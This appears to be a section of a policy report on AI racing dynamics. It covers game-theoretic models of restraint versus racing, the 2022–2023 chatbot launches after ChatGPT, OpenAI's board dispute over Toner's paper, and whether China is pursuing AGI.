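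As with Hendrycks and colleagues' military gamble, the choice depends on how bad defeat is compared with extinction. If the United States thought extinction more than twice as bad, and was sure that China would keep control, avoiding catastrophe would favor restraint. People have disagreed about which is worse. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton worried that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, and thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

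In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin by granting the assumptions of the case for racing for the sake of argument. They identify four: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or likely to. They first argue that racing is dangerous even if all four are true, then question whether AGI would give such an advantage and whether a rival is racing or likely to.

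Their most original argument is about safety research, which supporters of racing often expect to make the race safe. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a developer that can't stop without falling behind has little use for the answer. Racing also leaves researchers less time to learn about each generation of AI. If it doubles the pace of progress, they have half as long before a more powerful generation replaces the one they are studying.

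Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would be decisive. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A rival that fell further behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might open up a larger gap, but it would also make it more likely that no government controlled the result.

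They summarize the argument in three payoff tables. In the first, an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The second table lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for the dangers, which makes the outcome worse but leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. The third also lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 to reflect their doubts about a decisive advantage. Only in this table is racing not always the better choice, and even here it ties with holding back if the rival holds back.

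The tables understate the case against racing, because a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. The dangers should therefore count against winning alone as well as against a mutual race. In the illustration above, this change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, which is the situation that most worries supporters of racing.

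Rendall and colleagues, who include Katzke and Futerman, identify the dangers as losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They are less convinced that a rival would attack than Katzke and Futerman are in their own paper, because governments might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and a nuclear power would hesitate to bomb another over its data centers. They expect the risk of an attack to grow if a rival could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

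Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the winner would use part of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. They point out that the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. A lead gives a government time to be cautious, but a government that sees no need for caution will use that time to get further ahead.

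### Why racers might race anyway

All these arguments are about what rational players would do if they believed the danger was large, and many players may not believe that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each, and two who never do expect 68 each if the accumulated risk is zero. Both prefer the unsafe race until that risk exceeds about 13%. Below that level they aren't in a trap, because an agreement to be safe would make both of them worse off by their own reckoning.

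*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that two of the people in charge, Amodei and Elon Musk, have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. But these are estimates of the total danger, while *q* in the illustration is the danger that one racer adds. A chief executive can believe that the total is 10% and that their own company reduces it.

Experts have trouble even agreeing on what they are estimating. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an AI safety event that was asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring the AI wouldn't send out probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the members differed so widely because they had different futures in mind.

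A race can be against the interest of a country, or even a company, without being against the interest of the person who decides whether to race. As Grace writes in Time, most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot. Suppose winning is worth 300 to a company's leader and nothing else in the illustration changes. At a risk of 10%, the original players had no reason to race, but this leader would race whatever the rival did. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raises a more personal motive: someone who would otherwise die of old age could live for a very long time if superintelligence came soon.

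In a stag hunt, the worse it is to lose, the less mistrust it takes to make racing the better choice. At a risk of 4% in the illustration, a player should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 40% likely to race. If losing means subjugation and is worth −100 instead of 0, the game is still a stag hunt, but a 7% chance that the rival will race is enough to make racing the better choice. Aschenbrenner's warnings about defeat therefore matter even if he is wrong to think that no agreement could hold, because if defeat would be as bad as he says, less mistrust would be enough to break an agreement.

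A single optimist can also start the race. If one player puts the risk at 2% and the other puts it at 4%, the first will race whatever the second does. The second knows this and does slightly better by racing too, at −34 instead of −40, although it believes that both are giving up 60. Proof that the optimist had kept its promises so far would not reassure the second player, since the optimist would still gain by breaking them. To prevent the race, the second player would have to convince the optimist that the danger was greater or lower the payoff from racing.

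## Whether firms' release decisions created the competition of 2022–2023

A race can start because one company thinks another is about to move, and something like this seems to have happened in November 2022. At least three companies then had chatbots they could have released to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and within five months Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Baidu and Alibaba had all shown their own chatbots. Critics of race rhetoric can argue that OpenAI launched by free choice and so set off the competition that companies now describe as unavoidable. Their opponents can reply that OpenAI already felt it was competing when it chose to launch.

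### The chatbots that stayed private

Google announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, but let outsiders try it only in limited tests. According to Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023), Google's internal progress matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT, and the company held back because it worried about possible harms. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave different reasons in 2025. He said the chatbot "still had a lot of issues", as Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. He also said that Google had more reputation to lose than OpenAI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Waiting also suited Google's business, which earned most of its money from advertisements next to search results.

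Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began deploying Claude only when "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. Amodei later added in a podcast interview that an early release could have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks, according to NDTV, which also reports that Anthropic lost a lead in the market because of the delay. Amodei had an interest in telling the story this way, but Anthropic had published the main facts in March 2023, within a year of training the model.

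This was only partial restraint, because Anthropic still built the model. A company that worries about starting a race can decline to train a model, train it in secret, let word of it get out, or release it, and each option is likely to speed up rivals more than the one before. Anthropic stopped short of release, but word of its work seems to have got out.

### Two weeks in November 2022

For most of 2022, OpenAI planned to release GPT-4, a much stronger model than its existing ones, in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for people to try it with. A New York Times column by Kevin Roose (February 3, 2023), reprinted in Picciano's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023), describes how that plan changed. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model. ChatGPT came out 13 days later. Roose's sources said some executives feared that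 a rival would upstage OpenAI by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4, and thought feedback on the older model would help them improve the new one.

A Forbes article from the same month, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that fall to work on tools for particular fields. The company reversed that decision in November, after those tools had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a burst of activity in AI. Reuters reported in 2026 that rumors of a rival project at Anthropic led Altman to bring a planned launch forward to within about two weeks.

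These accounts are compatible. The fear Roose reported nine weeks after the launch is the same one Reuters later connected with Anthropic. It is unclear from these accounts how much that fear mattered to Altman compared with the wish for feedback or the failure of the other tools.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to attract so much attention. Employees knew that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and that Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted that ChatGPT would get at most one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. The nonprofit board that controlled the company had no chance to consider the release beforehand. Helen Toner, then a director, later said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

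The critics have a strong case here. OpenAI's executives were under pressure, but they could have kept to their own schedule. They had put the same chatbot aside only weeks earlier, and no successful rival chatbot was taking their customers.

People who believe competitive pressure drives releases can cite the same facts. The executives dropped a plan they had followed all year because they thought another company was about to release a product, and by Reuters' account a rumor was enough to convince them. The rumor was about Anthropic, which was deliberately holding back. If Anthropic's restraint did not keep its closest rival from hurrying, asking each company to be responsible may not achieve much.

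But if Anthropic's own account is accurate, the rumor was misleading. Anthropic had a model but did not intend to launch first, so OpenAI hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic was not about to make. Mistaken distrust was enough to cause the rush, as in a failed stag hunt. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was going to release a chatbot within months anyway, and Google might also have launched one.

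### From one launch to many

ChatGPT had a million users within five days and more than 30 million within two months. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Google reacted. Over nine days, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the company's whole agenda and decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to abandon their usual caution. Google created a "green lane" that let some products through its reviews faster. Fortune (2023) reported that Google told one AI team in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT".

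Google could have gone on testing, but the launch of ChatGPT had made waiting riskier, because people might now take their questions to ChatGPT instead of Google's search engine. The launch had also made it safer for Google to release a chatbot of its own. Pichai said in 2025 that he was excited when ChatGPT launched because "the window had shifted". He seems to have meant that the public would now put up with a flawed chatbot, even from Google.

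Microsoft had more freedom. In January 2023 it reached a deal to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, according to The Week's *2023*. It then challenged Google's most profitable business by putting OpenAI's technology into its own search engine, Bing, which had a small share of the market and therefore little to lose. It could have used the technology only in its office software and cloud services, where it was already strong.

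The next few months were crowded:

| Date in 2023 | Decision |
|---|---|
| February 6 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| February 7 | Microsoft launches the new Bing |
| February 24 | Meta offers its language model LLaMA to researchers |
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| March 16 | Baidu presents Ernie Bot |
| March 21 | Google opens Bard to the public |
| April | Alibaba presents its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen |

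Google's haste hurt it almost at once. An advertisement for Bard included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on February 8 Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. The Week reports that Google admitted it had not thought Bard was ready for the public. Investors may have been punishing Google for being slow, but they may equally have been punishing it for hastily showing a product that made mistakes.

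Meta's decision was the hardest to reverse, because it could not withdraw LLaMA once copies had spread. It gave the model to researchers for free, and within about two weeks anyone could download a copy online. *Generative AI Everywhere*, a review of the year's developments, reports that Falcon, Mistral and many other open models soon followed, and that many of them performed about as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Meta could have kept LLaMA on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

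Baidu's plans for a chatbot were public by early February 2023. The US had imposed chip controls in October 2022, so the rivalry between the US and Chinese governments was older than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's launch had more effect on what Chinese companies chose to build than on that rivalry.

The New York Times, which interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers about these months, reported that fears of rogue chatbots and legal trouble had slowed the large companies but mattered much less once ChatGPT was out. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, calls the result "a race to the bottom" in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. The evidence that ChatGPT changed its rivals' behavior is strong, especially at Google, where the change came within days and the executives responsible have described it themselves.

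### OpenAI's forecast of its own effect

OpenAI knew that its releases could speed up a race, since it asked forecasters to estimate the effect of releasing GPT-4. It described the results in the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in March 2023. OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety research and testing before the launch.

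OpenAI chose forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes in the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration in AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received in 2020.

OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It published no figures for the size of these effects, so outsiders cannot tell whether waiting would have reduced the risk greatly or only trivially. It also called its forecasting method experimental. Delay had drawbacks too, since OpenAI wanted people to benefit from the model and wanted to learn from how they used it.

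OpenAI added that recent launches had taught it that quiet publicity has limited effect, especially when people can easily try something new. Altman introduced ChatGPT as "an early demo", and he later asked Brockman to delete a tweet saying it had two million users. According to Roose, Altman was worried about inflated expectations and a regulatory backlash. Neither step did much to reduce the excitement, because users filled Twitter with screenshots of their conversations. A waiting list would probably have slowed it more than a modest announcement did.

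In a second study, on other countries, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect them by increasing demand for competing products abroad. Baidu's presentation two days after GPT-4 came out is consistent with this, though Baidu had planned it well before then. OpenAI also listed causes of acceleration outside its control, including government innovation policies, know-how that scientists share with one another, and export control agreements.

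OpenAI therefore regarded its own launch as one of several causes of the race, which makes it hard for the company to claim that it was only keeping up with others.

The system card also quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. The promise covered only the last stage before AGI, so it didn't apply in 2022, when, if Reuters is right, OpenAI was rushing to get ahead of a safety-conscious rival.

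### The paper that divided OpenAI's board

In October 2023, while still on OpenAI's board, Toner published a harsher assessment of the ChatGPT launch in *Decoding Intentions*. She wrote the paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for CSET, the Georgetown University center where she was director of strategy. It is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word. Any company can say it cares about safety, so outsiders learn more from what it is willing to give up.

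Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds of cost. A company can stake its reputation on a public commitment, pay a cost upfront, accept a future cost, or pay for something now that it may later earn back. They classify Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as a future cost, because the company gave up future revenue it could not recover. They write that Anthropic, by waiting for another company to release a similar product, showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur.

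They were less impressed by OpenAI. Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks liked its system card, but the authors thought it had done little for the company's wider reputation on safety because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. They noted that OpenAI had not published such detailed safety tests for ChatGPT, presumably because its business customers were already using GPT-3.5.

Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot was a real sacrifice, but it was a poor signal in 2022 because the company did not explain it publicly until March 2023. A rival could know that the model existed without knowing that Anthropic meant to hold it back. An announcement might have reassured OpenAI, but it would also have confirmed that Anthropic had a chatbot, and OpenAI might not have believed a promise from a company founded by former OpenAI employees.

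According to Metz, Mickle and Isaac in The New York Times, Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper and that it was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic study of how the public can judge the intentions of AI developers. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed removing her from the board.

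Shortly afterwards Sutskever joined Toner and two other directors in dismissing Altman instead. Nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. In an interview the following May, Toner accused him of lying to other directors after the paper appeared to push her off the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report that he had set directors against one another. The paper was probably not the main cause of his dismissal. Toner said the directors were already seriously discussing firing him because he had withheld information from them for years.

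Altman had some reason to complain. A director who publicly praises her company's main rival puts the company in a difficult position, and Toner's part in these events also means that the paper is not a neutral source on them. But OpenAI said its directors owed their duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", so it was part of their job to consider whether a launch had started a dangerous race. They learned of ChatGPT too late to consider the question before its release, and Altman objected when Toner raised it afterwards.

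In May 2024 Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Toner did not conclude that better executives would have solved the problem, and her position is close to the structural view of the race, even though she blamed a particular company for a particular decision.

### Whether, when and in what form

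How much OpenAI's choice mattered depends on what would have happened without it. The alternative closest to what happened is that its executives kept to their plan and released GPT-4, with chatbots, in early 2023. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 probably brought the boom forward by only a few months. Waiting might not have made the competition gentler, because the public's first popular chatbot would have been much more capable.

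If OpenAI had not released a chatbot at all, Pichai says Google would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line". He has an interest in making Google look close behind, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the upheaval there in December 2022. Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's release. If he is right, OpenAI hardly changed when Google released its first chatbot, but it did lead Google to release one that it did not think was ready.

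A rough calculation shows why one company's restraint may not be enough to prevent a boom. Suppose that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a 10% chance, in any month, of releasing a chatbot popular enough to start the boom, whatever the others did. The chance that at least one would do so within a year is 98%, or 92% without OpenAI. If each company's monthly chance is 2%, the chance within a year is 52% with OpenAI and 38% without it.

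But the companies were watching one another. Anthropic says it released Claude after the gap with public models had narrowed, and Google waited until another company had tested what the public would accept. If neither would have released a chatbot first, OpenAI could have delayed the boom much longer than the calculation implies by holding back. Meta's failed releases also suggest that not just any chatbot would have started the boom.

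The strongest evidence that the race was not inevitable comes from the years before ChatGPT. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. That June, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers. Other companies could now see that the approach worked, and Google and Meta could afford to copy it. Yet the journalist Karen Hao writes in her book on OpenAI that Google's leaders did not adopt a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until after ChatGPT. Meta's leaders were not interested either, and Chinese companies treated large language models as one research project among many. Hao concludes that nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, put as much money into the approach until ChatGPT proved popular with the public.

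For more than two years, scaling results and capital were not enough to produce the contest of 2023. There was some competition before then. World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money* describes a "ferocious competition" in Silicon Valley for control of AI years before 2023, and GPT-3 led DeepMind, Google's London lab, to put more resources into language models. But before ChatGPT, Google and Meta could let researchers explore the technology without reorganizing around it.

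The answer also depends on how far back one goes. OpenAI's rivals already had chatbots in November 2022, so holding back ChatGPT that month would probably have delayed the contest by months, or perhaps a year or two. Changing a decision made in 2019 would have made a bigger difference. Hao reports that Amodei, then at OpenAI, insisted on training GPT-3 with all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, although some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. If they had prevailed, the evidence that convinced others might have come much later. Anthropic might not have existed, since its founders came from OpenAI and several had worked on GPT-3. Amodei later argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. That argument is more convincing about 2026 than about 2019.

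OpenAI's decisions had a clearer influence on the form of the competition. The boom began with ChatGPT, a free consumer product, though OpenAI had been selling its models mainly to developers and businesses. ChatGPT could answer questions people usually typed into Google, so it directly threatened Google's search business. According to Axios, Google turned DeepMind from a research lab into a unit focused on products. Some of OpenAI's choices had little to do with rivals. Roose reports that several executives, including Altman, had found the safeguards on its image generator DALL-E 2 heavy-handed, and the company made ChatGPT less restrictive.

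The early launch may also have had benefits. It let millions of people try the technology and argue about it, and the open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared in March 2023. Competition among companies selling AI to businesses might have moved just as fast with much less public attention.

Some companies had a better excuse for hurrying than others. OpenAI was worried about a launch that had not happened. A month later, Google faced a product with more than a million users, so it could more fairly say it was responding to competition. Microsoft's search business faced no comparable threat. OpenAI could easily have waited at the start, but as more companies launched chatbots, the rest found it harder to stay out.

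This history doesn't show whether a company could wait today, because frontier firms now have far more customers and investors to lose. OpenAI has felt that pressure too. Goldman reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 over Google's new model, Gemini 3. He postponed other projects, including OpenAI's advertising plans, to improve ChatGPT.

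## Whether China and the United States are in the same race

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2025 paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies and that the story of a US–China race for global dominance is largely a fiction. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he sees little sign that China is trying.

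Whether he is right depends on what the two countries might be racing for. They compete in AI if each wants better technology, more customers and a stronger army than the other. They race to AGI if each is trying to build it first and will sacrifice other goals to do so. A government seeks decisive strategic advantage if it wants to use AGI to dominate its rivals permanently. Nobody in this debate denies that China competes in AI, so the dispute is about AGI and dominance.

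### Beijing's plans

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that the leadership wants AI mainly to help the economy move beyond cheap exports. Their best evidence is how the government reacted in 2024, when Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that performed about as well as Western ones. The government promoted the use of AI in business, when it could have started a huge national project to build AGI.

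This became the AI+ Initiative, which China's cabinet, the State Council, published on August 26, 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It calls for AI in factories, farms, schools and hospitals. Transformer points out that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

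Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, pointed out the same omission on a panel at Davos, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He said the policy did not mention chips either, and that the government understood the importance of both but cared more about spreading the technology. He was wrong about chips, because the State Council's policy promised to support "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" and faster progress on very large computing clusters. Such clusters could serve ordinary users or train a frontier model.

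In March 2026 China adopted its *15th Five-Year Plan*, which runs to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. On AGI, the planners promised only to encourage new technologies such as AI agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) nevertheless calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the forum, notes that the government left AGI out of its 2026 work report, which suggests that it considers AGI a longer-term goal.

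The phrase may not mean AGI, because the Chinese term, which Chinese planners have used since 2017, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks that translation no longer fits. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian points out that the planners listed general-purpose models separately, so they probably meant something more by "general AI". This is a good argument about the translation, but promising to explore something is far from deciding to race for it. Even Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced.

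How the Chinese government uses computing power is better evidence of its aims than its wording. A state that wanted AGI soon would have good reason to take chips from weaker users and give them to its best lab. Transformer reports no concerted effort to do this. In its five-year plan, the government left building and running data centers largely to the market and promised only feasibility studies for the very largest clusters. It is building a national network to pool computing power, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that the network is meant to send work to data centers with spare capacity. This makes better use of scarce chips, but it is very different from giving one lab enough of them to train a giant model.

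Chinese labs also have much less money. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. Chinese labs can't match OpenAI's effort with these resources, but they may still want to. The United States restricts the chips they can buy, so even a lab desperate to reach AGI first might have no more computing power than DeepSeek does.

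Observers still saw a difference in priorities in late 2026. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described Chinese officials as focused on the widespread use of AI that they could monitor and steer. Rendall and colleagues judged in October that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat America to superintelligence. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work in support, so their judgment is not fully independent of his.

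### What Chinese labs want

China's leading AI companies are more ambitious than its government. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. In 2025 he acknowledged that the lab was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that also handle other input, such as images. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), imagines an AI that acts in the physical world and learns from the results. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects AI to improve itself through many cycles of acting and learning. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* treats DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that the two countries are racing to AGI, and attributes the goal to China's national government as well as its companies.

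Some of this talk is salesmanship. Zhang described his vision shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public. Qian reports in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that "AGI" is also a business buzzword in China, and that Shanghai has an "AGI Bar" meant as a joke about the hype. But Qian found similar ideas among company founders, professors and scientists at state-backed institutes. Their incentives differ, so marketing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

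Many of them also have a different idea of AGI. The leading American labs expect AI that writes code to take over more and more AI research, until it can improve itself. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AI also has to learn by acting in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, considers robots crucial for this reason. Qian suggests that the chip shortage helps explain the preference, because China is much stronger in manufacturing than in computing power. China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. If these scientists are right, the two countries' labs are taking different routes to AGI, and the Chinese route is slower.

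Chinese labs are also doing some of the same work as American labs, but often describe it differently. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regarded as purely commercial, said AI was generating 80% of its new code. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented the work in terms of the government's targets for AI adoption and did not mention recursive self-improvement.

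By late 2026 some lab leaders were talking openly about self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence. If so, they may be racing to AGI without expecting it to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

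Chinese leaders have heard about these ideas too. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who writes about AGI, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival after an "intelligence explosion". The warning makes it harder to argue that everyone in Beijing sees AI as an ordinary technology like electricity. But fear of superintelligence can be a reason either to avoid a race or to try to win one. Some readers also took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

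### How far behind China is

For much of 2026, Chinese models seemed to be catching up with American ones. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence showing that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. But by December 8, according to Huxiu, no Chinese model ranked in the top ten of the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

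| Date in 2026 | Gap between the best American and Chinese models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4 points on the Artificial Analysis index | Huxiu |
| May | 9% | ChinaTechNews |
| June | 6% | ChinaTechNews |
| October | About 3% | China Daily |
| December | 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index | Huxiu |

The percentages and points are different measures, and Artificial Analysis also changed its index during the year. The new version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks for AI agents. Labs can't prepare for questions they haven't seen, so some of the apparent closeness in January may have come from models doing especially well on familiar tests. But America's lead also grew in the autumn, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

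Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months. A country that wants AI in its factories and hospitals can tolerate that delay, but for anyone who believes that the first AGI will decide everything, it could mean losing the race.

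The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 are evidence that at least some Chinese companies care about the frontier. A company content to stay behind would be unlikely to run thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a rival's answers. But copying is mainly a way to catch up, and a company that depended on it would struggle to reach AGI first.

It is unclear how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. Ahmed lists the recent crackdown on distillation, export controls, and problems with Chinese chips among the reasons the labs may fall further behind. Since all three affected the labs at about the same time, the widening gap doesn't show how much distillation had been helping. The Asia Society essay questions the claim that copying or theft explains most Chinese progress, and notes that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers.

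The two countries are most clearly in the same contest over military AI. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications, along with major policy documents. They report that the People's Liberation Army is moving toward what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and that Chinese military experts regard AI as "a focal point in major power competition". In its 2023 strategy for adopting AI, the Pentagon sought "decisive superiority on the battlefield for years to come". Each side has reason to worry about what the other is building. But armies can use AI to find targets, guide drones and plan operations without AGI, so their competition is poor evidence of a race to build AGI.

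### What each government chose

Both governments present their AI policies as responses to the other's actions. The United States imposed chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. By then, China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 had been public for five years, and a US national commission had warned in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". There was much less evidence that China was pursuing AGI, apart from Altman's doubtful 2017 claim that it was.

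Transformer, citing Wired, traces much of the work on the controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that concern about anyone misusing advanced AI became concern that China would misuse it or reach AGI first. The controls therefore responded to a real rivalry over technology and military power, but they came before there was any visible Chinese race for AGI. Their supporters can reply that waiting would have been foolish, because by the time China had shown that it wanted AGI, it might already have bought the chips to build it.

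The controls also changed what China did. In DigiChina's forum, Triolo describes the new five-year plan as "sharper" and "more security-driven" than the previous one, which the government had drafted before the controls. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Huawei displayed a system that links 8,192 chips to try to make up for the weakness of each one. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, supporters of the controls point out that Chinese chips are still two generations behind, while critics answer that Chinese companies can train models abroad. The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs while giving Beijing more reason to make its own chips, which it already wanted to do.

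The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, with the claim that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The evidence of Chinese competition was stronger by then, because DeepSeek had released R1 that January.

Several of the officials responsible did not think AGI was the finish line. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks took winning to mean that the world ran on American technology. China is also competing to have its technology used around the world. A month later, in the AI+ Initiative, it promised to develop open-source AI for the world and to help poorer countries use it. Chorzempa finds the Action Plan and the five-year plan strikingly similar, since both describe AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and use.

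The Action Plan was therefore a response to real competition for customers and influence, but the administration chose to call its goal "dominance". Chinese leaders could not be sure that this meant only selling more chips and software. Samm Sacks, who attended a conference in Shanghai that summer, reported that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made it hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is only one person's remark, but an American government worried about reckless Chinese AI should most want to help the people in China who argue for guardrails.

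China made choices too. It announced its goal for 2030 voluntarily, and American officials who took this as a challenge were responding to a real goal. It now uses subsidies to reduce its dependence on American technology. According to Charles Sun, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, some data centers that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage in government purchasing. Chorzempa also notes the military language in the five-year plan, including a call to "storm heavily fortified positions".

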